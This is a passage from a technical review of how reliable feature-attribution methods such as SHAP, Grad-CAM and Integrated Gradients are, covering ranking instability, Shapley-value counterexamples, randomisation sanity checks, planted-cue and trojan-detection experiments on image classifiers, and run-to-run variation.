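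Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead. To find out whether a network depends on a watermark, one changes the watermark's pixels at random, runs the network each time and checks whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, any sizeable reaction must extend over a range of pixel values, so one can calculate the probability that random trials will find it. In their example, the watermark covers ten pixels, and the question is whether a 5 per cent change in them can shift the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs detect such a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to an open search. It also tests only the features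 someone has chosen, whereas a heatmap may draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought to test.

### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Bilodeau and colleagues consider attributions for one model at a time. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They rank features by overall importance, for example by the average size of each feature's SHAP values across all patients, and define three properties:

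- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attribution for the first is higher.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A ranking is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

Here, "faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the attribution scores, which may misrepresent the model, and "complete" does not mean that the scores add up to the prediction.

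The four-line proof starts with two closely correlated features and two good models, one of which gives the first feature a higher score while the other gives the second a higher score. A ranking faithful to both models would have to put each feature above the other. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so it contradicts one of them unless the features are tied, and a complete ranking has no ties. Under the strict definition of faithfulness, faithfulness and stability already conflict, because features with different scores must be ranked in order. A tie is faithful only in the looser sense that it contradicts neither model.

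Models that rank two features in opposite orders must exist if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Swapping the two inputs of a model that relies more on the first feature produces a model that has the same error rate but relies more on the second. Retraining is then equally likely to produce either order. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found that the order of the two features was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

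Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The central theorem assumes only that opposed models exist. Other results rest on 16 added axioms, which the computer accepts without proof. Some of these axioms describe boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They imply that the tree-building procedure uses the favoured feature of a correlated pair 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as often as the other, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 5.26. In the paper's simulations, it was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. The computer check guarantees that the formula follows from the axioms, but the simulations suggest that the axioms describe real boosted trees poorly.

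To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, with different random seeds, and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, 3 or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Of the 77 datasets, 52 were unstable (68 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56 to 77 per cent). Instability was more common in datasets with at least 20 features (40 of 43) than in those with fewer (12 of 34).

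Twenty models are too few to detect mild instability reliably. The survey has a 32 per cent chance of detecting a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 10 per cent, and a 79 per cent chance if the true rate is 20 per cent. Caraker and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. But the survey can also overstate instability, because a single pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. A pair with a true rate of only 5 per cent will count as unstable 7.5 per cent of the time, so a dataset with ten such pairs, if they vary independently, has a better than even chance of counting as unstable. This may partly explain why datasets with many features almost always counted as unstable. A swap between two features that hardly matter also counts as much as a swap at the top of the ranking. The 68 per cent is the share of datasets with at least one pair that looked unstable, and the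 chance that a given SHAP ranking would change in some important way could be much lower.

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train about 25 models, average each feature's importance over all of them and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. In simulated data, averaging reduced the rate at which correlated features changed places from between 16 and 19 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. Some pairs need more models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei still changed places 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and stopped doing so only with 50. The number of models needed to get the order right 95 per cent of the time is about

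2.71 × *σ*²/Δ²

where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and *σ* is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gap is half as large, one needs four times as many models.

Averaging SHAP values across models helps a scientist who wants to know which measurements this kind of model tends to rely on. It is less useful to a doctor checking a prediction, because the hospital runs one model, whose ranking stays the same until somebody retrains it. Two features can tie across 25 models even if the hospital's own model uses only one of them. For a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest showing its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, next to the averaged ones.

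### High scores for features that make no difference

Shapley values can also mislead when there is only one model and the software calculates them exactly. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) say that a set of features settles a prediction if fixing those features at their present values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. They consider only minimal sets, which would no longer settle the prediction if any feature were removed. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

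Their example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs. It behaves like an alarm that sounds only when its mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. Suppose the switch is off and no sensor has tripped, so the alarm is silent. With no sensor tripped, it would be silent with the switch in either position, so the switch is irrelevant to this prediction. Yet the switch's Shapley value is 0.17, while each sensor's is −0.12, so a chart sorted by the size of the scores would put the switch at the top.

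The arithmetic is correct. If all settings of the four inputs are equally likely, the alarm sounds in 3 cases out of 16. Learning that the switch is off raises the probability to 3 in 8. The Shapley formula gives the switch credit for such increases, even though the switch is unimportant in this case because of the state of the sensors.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of input values, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one combination. These errors affected about 10 per cent and 0.16 per cent of all individual predictions, respectively. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur with any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley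 Values for Explainability* (2023) describes cases in which a relevant feature scores zero. None of these figures is an error rate for medical software, because a function picked at random from all possible ones has little in common with a model trained on patient data.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. It argues that a score of zero for a crucial feature will mislead people whatever the score is meant to measure. It also points to an earlier promise by advocates of the method that a feature with no influence on a prediction would score zero. The formula guarantees this only for a feature that never affects the output, whatever the inputs. The mute switch does affect the alarm when one sensor has tripped, so the formula can give the switch a nonzero score even when no sensor has tripped.

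The most constructive response has been to change *v*(*S*), the value that the formula assigns to each set of known features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the misrankings to the usual choice of *v* and proposes alternatives. For instance, if *v*(*S*) is 1 when the features in *S* determine the prediction and 0 otherwise, each sensor in the example scores one third and the switch scores zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the flaws solely to the choice of *v* and reports that the alternatives remove all of them. However, the repaired scores are at least as hard to compute, and they measure something different from the scores that standard SHAP software produces.

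### Whether Shapley values measure importance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the analogy with a game because the analyst partly chooses the list of features, while a game's players are fixed. In the earlier model that multiplies two inputs, each input has a SHAP value of 0.375 at (1, 1). If a third input is added that always copies the second, the predictions stay the same, but under conditional SHAP the first input's score rises to 0.417, and the second input and its copy get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. If the copy stands in for a protected characteristic, two auditors of what is in effect the same model could report different figures for that characteristic's influence. Interventional SHAP has the problem with impossible cases described earlier, so Kumar and colleagues think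 both versions are flawed.

Another objection is to additivity, the rule that when two models are added together, each feature's score in the combined model is the sum of its scores in the two parts. Shapley needed a rule of this kind to derive a unique formula. It suits models that add up the effects of their features, but gives odd results for models that multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. Each feature then gets exactly half of the output, whatever its own value. If the values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both features score 0.5, although one value is a hundred times as large as the other. Equal scores are defensible, since the output would be zero if either feature were zero, but a reviewer can't tell from them that one value is extreme.

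Kumar and colleagues also argue that people usually want to know why one outcome occurred instead of another. A SHAP score instead compares the prediction with an average, and the model may not predict that average for any patient. A positive score also doesn't show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In their example, the model is *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2 but already has the highest possible output, so raising *x* further would lower it.

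Other researchers have answers to parts of this objection. Merrick and Taly let the user choose the cases for comparison, which at least makes the question explicit. Frye and colleagues drop the rule that all orderings of the features count equally, and use only orderings in which causes come before their effects. In the example with the copied input, the copy would then get no credit and the other scores would return to 0.375. Kumar and colleagues reply that the scores now depend on how much the analyst knows about causes. Chen and colleagues would choose between the two versions of SHAP according to the analyst's purpose. Each of these answers narrows the question that the score is supposed to address, which means accepting much of the objection.

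### Where attributions remain informative

Most of these results do not apply to linear models. If a linear model's features are independent, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the exact effect of raising the feature by one unit. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends this to models that are nearly linear. It shows that if a method is complete and linear and meets a condition called sensitivity, its scores equal the gradient times the input, plus a remainder whose size depends on how sharply the model curves. In the example 10*x*(1 − *x*), the gradient at 1 is −10 and the curvature adds 10, so the score is 0. In a model with little curvature, the score would be close to the gradient times the input.

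Feature rankings can be unstable even when the model is linear. The lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. Caraker and colleagues count it as an extreme case because the feature it keeps gets all the credit and it may keep a different one after retraining.

For more complex models, an attribution is informative only if the user already knows something about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. They proved that SHAP is not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, and that gradients are not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable.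 Both become informative when the class of possible models is restricted further. Even exact SHAP values, which TreeSHAP can compute for a tree, may therefore rule out very little.

Attribution methods are more reliable for narrow questions. The gradient correctly shows how the output changes with a sufficiently small change in one feature, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a test based on it can reach perfect sensitivity and specificity for that question. A SHAP score correctly gives a feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the baseline, under the chosen *v* and Shapley's rule for dividing the gap. In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey likewise conclude that such results have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them.

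How often attributions fail for trained models has to be measured. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers many functions that no training procedure would produce, so attributions for a particular pneumonia network may be far more reliable than in the worst case. The theorem gives no way to tell whether they are. A hospital that suspects its network relies on a marker can cover the marker on a few hundred films, run the network again and compare its output scores. An unusual-looking patch might itself change the scores, so the hospital should also cover an equally large area where there is no marker.

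## Tests with randomised models and planted cues

Researchers test attribution methods on cases where they know part of what the heatmap should show. They can't count a method's errors directly on a real pneumonia-detection network, because nobody knows the correct heatmaps for it. They can replace a network's weights with random numbers, which should change its heatmaps, or train a network to depend on a cue they chose, which its heatmaps should then mark.

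### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a weight test and a label test. For the weight test, they drew a heatmap, replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers and drew the heatmap again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that gives it the same heatmap cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In some runs they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and in others they randomised a single layer and left the rest trained. They randomised their largest network, Inception v3, in 17 steps after training it to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

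The label test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it matched more than 95 per cent of those labels. It could do this only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

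Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps in three ways. Rank correlation measures how similarly two heatmaps rank the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The third measure compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the weight test their maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU unit. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from a Guided Backpropagation map, so it has the same fault.

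After several steps of randomisation, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the shape of the bird in the photograph, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value, so the picture itself remains visible in the map. A viewer could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation from a working network.

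Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looks much like a Guided Backpropagation map. A radiologist who sees a lung shadow outlined on such a map may conclude that the network used the shadow, even though an edge detector would have outlined it too.

Grad-CAM's pass rests on visual inspection and measures other than SSIM, because on Inception v3 its maps kept about as high an SSIM under randomisation as those of the two methods that failed. Later tests of related methods are consistent with this verdict. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) measured the rank correlation between maps from trained and randomised networks, where a value near zero counts as a pass. It was −0.082 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and 0.015 for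 Grad-SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the output of DeepLift SHAP, a relative of the Deep SHAP method for neural networks, also changed when the weights were randomised.

Passing the weight test is a minimum requirement for a heatmap method. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a heatmap marks what the model used. A program that used a network's weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would also pass, because new weights would produce a new pattern.

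### Objections to the weight test

The outcome depends partly on the images. MNIST, one of the collections in the 2018 experiments, consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. A random network's heatmap may well highlight the digit, because there is nothing else in the picture, and the correct heatmap for a trained network may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the similarity between the two maps then cannot be used to judge the method. They designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but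 both halves of the image for a random network.

Their evidence consists of example pictures, and they chose tasks for which training would change the network's early layers. That may explain the disagreement. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on the VGG-16 network in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the output of Guided Backpropagation again did not depend on the weights of the later layers. If a method's output depends on the early layers but not the later ones, it will not reveal a fault in the later ones.

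A more damaging objection concerns SSIM. For two maps *A* and *B*, the index for a patch is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a map's mean within the patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor becomes very small. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that pure noise gets an almost perfect result in the weight test. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

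Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same when a model's weights are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should score low in both heatmaps. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals past some layers. After the researchers randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the model's class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have exaggerated the difference. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below both in the weight test.

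Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each heatmap over about 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which removes much of the noise. This narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. The other drops the comparison of pictures altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

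score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The entropy of the attribution values, ξ, is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. A positive score is a good result for the method. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and image dataset.

Test results also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to three detectors, which are programs that locate objects in photographs. They judged 15 detections by eye and awarded points for signs that the maps had changed. Guided Backpropagation got 7 points on one detector, 5 on another and 1 on the third. The detector with 7 points contains no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and works like the plain gradient. Grad-CAM may therefore get a different result on a hospital's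 network than it did on Inception v3.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. The weight test is still a reasonable way to catch a method that ignores the weights entirely, and Møller and colleagues used it for that in 2026. But how much an explanation changes is a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass.

### Planted backgrounds and stickers

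Planting a cue allows a stricter test, because the researcher knows where the heatmap should be bright. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a network learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, the researchers tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, and it sorted 97 per cent correctly. They then compared the maps of 15 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP but not Grad-CAM, with a mask that marked only the background.

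The researchers concluded that the methods had found the cue. Against the plain mask, 13 of the 15 methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 (KernelSHAP scored 0.58), and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, but the researchers had weighted that mask by an attribution of the background without the animal, which makes agreement easier. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored 0.075 on the first mask and 0.98 on the second. A background is also easy to find because it fills so much of the picture.

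The same methods were little help with wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared the heatmaps for those images with heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. The heatmaps were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A dog labelled "bird" still gets a heatmap that looks normal. This is a concern for models trained on automatically extracted labels, such as CheXNet, because reviewers cannot tell from such a heatmap that the model learned from mistakes.

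Small cues are harder to find than backgrounds. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer when it detects a trigger. They pasted small stickers into about one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels. After training, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog about 96 per cent of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs with such stickers and calculated the correlation between each heatmap and the sticker's position.

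Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and a sampling estimate of Shapley values, beat the edge detector modestly on average. KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and Guided Grad-CAM were not among them. Occlusion covers each part of the image in turn and records how much the score changes, so it is close to the direct test of covering a suspicious marker. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small cues, very large ones and cues that work only in combination.

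An earlier analysis of the experiment found that all but one of the 16 methods almost always did worse than a completely blank map. It used the average difference between the heatmap and a mask with 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. The sticker covers about 8 per cent of the image, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.08. A heatmap with 1 on the sticker and 0.1 everywhere else clearly shows the sticker, but has a higher error of 0.09. By this measure most methods usually beat the edge detector, whereas few did by correlation. The comparison with a blank map is therefore weak evidence that the heatmaps were useless, and the correlations are a better guide.

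Neither experiment included ordinary Grad-CAM. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a defence against trojans, examined earlier defences that try to remove the trigger by cutting out the brightest parts of a Grad-CAM map. In its example, those parts were normal features of the image and missed the main part of the trigger. Using such coarse maps also greatly reduced the share of tampered images that the defence caught. The paper was promoting a rival technique, but the result is what one would expect from a heatmap with so few cells.

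### Cues that nobody is looking for

In these experiments, the researchers chose images that contained the cue and knew where to look for it. A hospital that buys a model may not know that it relies on a marker. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the network estimated the child's stage of development, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

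They checked each network by pasting the cue on to images that the network had assigned to some other class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They then tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For images containing the tag, the table shows how closely two of these methods' heatmaps matched the tag's position, measured by SSIM.

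| Images | Gradient, network relies on tag | Gradient, normal network | Integrated Gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated Gradients, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it nearly as strongly when the network ignored it. For the dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network than in the one that relied on the tag. Some of the agreement between the heatmaps and the mask may come from the large empty areas they share, so the difference between the two networks is more informative than either figure alone, and that difference is small. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag could easily reject a sound model. With the blurred background, no method reliably showed that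 the network depended on the blur.

If nobody suspects the tag, people may look only at films without one, where the heatmap has no tag to highlight. The heatmaps of the two kinds of network differed on such films, with an SSIM of 0.37 for gradients on hand X-rays. A hospital with only one network couldn't make that comparison, and the difference wouldn't show what was wrong. The hospital is more likely to discover the problem if the tag appears on many of its own films, since someone may notice that the heatmaps often highlight the same corner. Given the false alarms, that pattern would still be only a reason to investigate.

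For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues advise testers to use images that contain the suspected cue and to draw the heatmap for the class associated with it. Testers who can do this can also test the model directly by pasting the cue on to clean images, as the researchers did. Attributions would be most useful when nobody suspects a cue yet, but in these experiments they were least reliable in that situation.

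*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares explanations from networks that rely on a cue with those from networks that do not. This measures whether the explanations contain any trace of that reliance, but a hospital rarely has a version of its model without the problem to compare against, and would presumably use that version if it did.

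Software can sometimes find signs of tampering that people would miss. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes detectors that look for models in which a few features have unusually high importance. Among models that screen PDF files for malware, the best result was an ROC-AUC of 0.99, meaning that the detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 99 per cent of the time. According to the report, the approach may not work for models that locate objects or outline regions in images, because triggers in those models usually leave no clear anomaly in the attributions.

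### Insertion and deletion scores

Networks with planted cues are artificial, and a method that finds a planted smiley face may still fail on a real X-ray. Insertion and deletion scores work on any network and any image. They extend the earlier removal tests by changing the image step by step. For the insertion score, the software starts with a blurred image, restores pixels from highest attribution to lowest and records the predicted probability after each step. For the deletion score, it starts with the full image and blacks out pixels in the same order. Each score is the average probability over all steps, which equals the area under the curve. A good attribution has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so researchers often subtract the deletion score from the insertion score.

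Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives it a 0.8 probability of pneumonia. If restoring the patches in the heatmap's order gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the insertion score is their average, 0.775. If removing them in the same order gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is 0.125. The combined score is the difference, 0.65. A heatmap that ranked the most important patch last would score much lower.

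These scores have the same weakness as the simpler removal tests, because the altered images are unlike the training data. Air appears black on a chest X-ray, so blacking out part of a lung might create something that resembles a pneumothorax. Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps some of the original information. The choice of fill changes the scores. Møller and colleagues tested RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image many times, and on one network it scored 0.267 when they filled the gaps with black and 0.198 when they used blur.

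One way round the problem is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) credits this procedure to Hooker and colleagues. Because the new classifier has learned from images with gaps, the gaps no longer confuse it. If the heatmaps marked important pixels, it should be much less accurate than the original. However, the new classifier may not use the same evidence as the original. If an X-ray shows two signs of pneumonia and the original network used only one, the new classifier can learn the other and stay accurate. A faithful heatmap will then get a poor result.

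Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce heatmaps that maximise these scores. Their method, Ra-NEM, had an average combined score of 0.494 across four image networks and 1,000 photographs, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.390 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.343 for Grad-SHAP. They trained it with black, blur and random noise to make the result less dependent on one kind of filling. On the network where they compared all three fillings, Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order with each, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.20 with black to 0.06 with blur.

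A method should do well on a score it was trained on, so Ra-NEM's lead is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same lead would be for a method designed on other grounds. Ra-NEM may have learned in part which pixels most affect a network's output when the rest of the image is missing, and reviewers never look at such images. The scores also rely on the assumption that one ranking can work for every number of pixels. This is true only if the best ten pixels, for example, are always among the best eleven, which Møller and colleagues themselves call unrealistic for many models. If a network recognises pneumonia either from two faint signs together or from one strong sign alone, the best single patch may not belong to the best pair, in which case no heatmap can get the top score at both sizes.

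## How much attributions change between runs, models and methods

The features ranked as most important for a patient can change when a hospital reruns SHAP, retrains its model or switches to another attribution method. A change between runs is an error if the model and method are the same. A change after retraining or switching methods can be correct, because the new model may use different evidence or the new method may measure something different.

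| What changes | Does the model change? | Should the attribution change? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample inside KernelSHAP | No | No |
| Random draw of baseline cases from the same group | No | No |
| Group used as the baseline | No | Yes, because the comparison is different |
| Slight noise in the input | No | Only if the model behaves differently there |
| Training run or type of network | Yes | Yes, if the new model uses different evidence |
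| Attribution method | No | Possibly, because methods measure different things |

### Two runs on the same model

KernelSHAP estimates its scores from a sample of feature sets, so two runs can differ even with the same model, patient and baseline. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, traced this to how the program chooses which sets to evaluate. With 15 features and a limit of 1,200 sets, it first evaluates the 30 sets that contain one feature or all but one, then the 210 that contain two or all but two. It draws the remaining 960 at random from the other 32,526. On measurements of dry beans, three runs with identical settings selected different groups of four features for the same bean. Over 20 runs with a limit of 200 sets, the overlap between the selected features was 0.74, where 1 means that every run selected the same ones.

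Kelodjou and colleagues propose evaluating the sets strictly in this order and stopping at the end of a complete group. With 15 features and a budget of 240, no sets are chosen at random, so the scores are the same every time. They report that this did not make the explanations less faithful in their experiments. It could make them less faithful for other models, because the program never evaluates sets of 3 to 12 features, and any resulting error would recur in every run. Grad-CAM and TreeSHAP do not have this random variation between runs, because neither samples feature sets.

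SHAP attributions also vary with the cases randomly drawn as the baseline. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with the same model, drawing 100 new training cases as the baseline each time. The SHAP library's tutorials often use a baseline of this size. One model was a neural network that used ten features to predict whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on their payments. With so few features, KernelSHAP could evaluate every set of features, so the differences between runs came from the baseline. The top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, it differed in 4.4 per cent of pairs (German loans) and 5.9 per cent (diabetes).

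In the borrower data, the total change in the scores almost never reached Hwang and colleagues' threshold for disagreement, yet the set of top three features differed in 49 per cent of pairs. If two features score 0.050 and 0.048, a shift of 0.003 is enough to swap them. Such swaps are harmless to a reader who sees that the scores are nearly equal, but they matter more to a rejected borrower who is told only the main reasons.

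Feature rankings can be unstable even for confident predictions. The model for German loans gave one applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and two of the runs had no top-three feature in common. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

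Increasing the baseline from 100 to 1,600 cases cut disagreement about the borrowers' top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. Another option is to summarise the training data in 100 representative points with a clustering method called k-means. Repeated runs then agreed closely, but often on different features from those for the full training set. For a decision tree trained on the borrower data, the top three differed in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random draws. An analyst who checked only whether runs agreed would therefore have chosen the worse baseline.

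### Noise, duplicates and a reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index of how much an attribution changes under ordinary conditions. They base it on four axioms:

- Slight noise in the input should change the attribution only slightly.
- Two features with the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, should count as one.
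- Small updates to the model should cause small changes in the attribution.
- A slight shift in the population should change the average attribution only slightly.

For each condition, they measure the average distance Δ between the original attribution and the new one, and calculate

index = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The index is 1 for identical attributions and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Under random noise, SHAP scored about 0.51 on recordings of brain activity, 0.57 on data about people's movements and 0.51 on electricity demand. Integrated Gradients scored about 0.50 on all three, but 0.99 on small photographs.

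These figures are hard to interpret. With an ordinary distance, the index depends on the size of the scores, so a method that divided all its scores by 100 would look far more reliable without being steadier. Sengupta and colleagues warn against comparing results for images with results for tables. One of their values of Δ for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for a distance. On all three datasets, randomly generated scores changed less from one time step to the next than SHAP's did, so random numbers score as more reliable over time on the index. The axioms are a useful list of conditions to test, but the results are weak evidence about which method is best.

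Sengupta and colleagues also tested a method that returns the same scores for every input. It got a perfect 1 for stability over time, but predictions made from its scores in a follow-up task were no better than always guessing the average (an R² of −0.0002, where 1 is perfect). Multiplying the gradient by the input scored only 0.21 for stability but reached an R² of 0.87. They conclude that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though "necessary" is too strong for models whose own outputs change sharply in response to noise.

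### New models with similar accuracy

Retraining can change an attribution because the new model works differently. Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of changing the training seed and changing the baseline sample. Retraining generally changed the rankings more on the two small datasets, while the baseline sample mattered more on two datasets with about 45,000 cases each. A likely reason is that models using different features are more likely to perform equally well when the dataset is small.

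Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, treat a feature's importance as a distribution instead of a single number. They draw a new training set at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, which statisticians call a bootstrap sample. They then train a new model, compute its SHAP scores and repeat the process many times. Their summary score for a feature is

RoSHAP = (1 − *P*₀) × *m*²/*s*

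where *P*₀ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, *m* is the median of its nonzero scores and *s* is the standard deviation. A feature ranks high if its scores are large and vary little between runs.

The RoSHAP paper compared a single SHAP run with RoSHAP, which uses repeated runs, on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the outcome. The single run put five of the ten in its top 12 according to the paper's table (four according to its text), and gave the feature with the strongest signal a score of zero. RoSHAP put eight of the ten in the top 12 with either 1,000 runs or ten. The lowest-ranked informative feature was 85th with 1,000 runs, while a different one was lowest with ten runs, at 317th. A few runs can therefore find the strong signals but may rank a weaker one far down the list.

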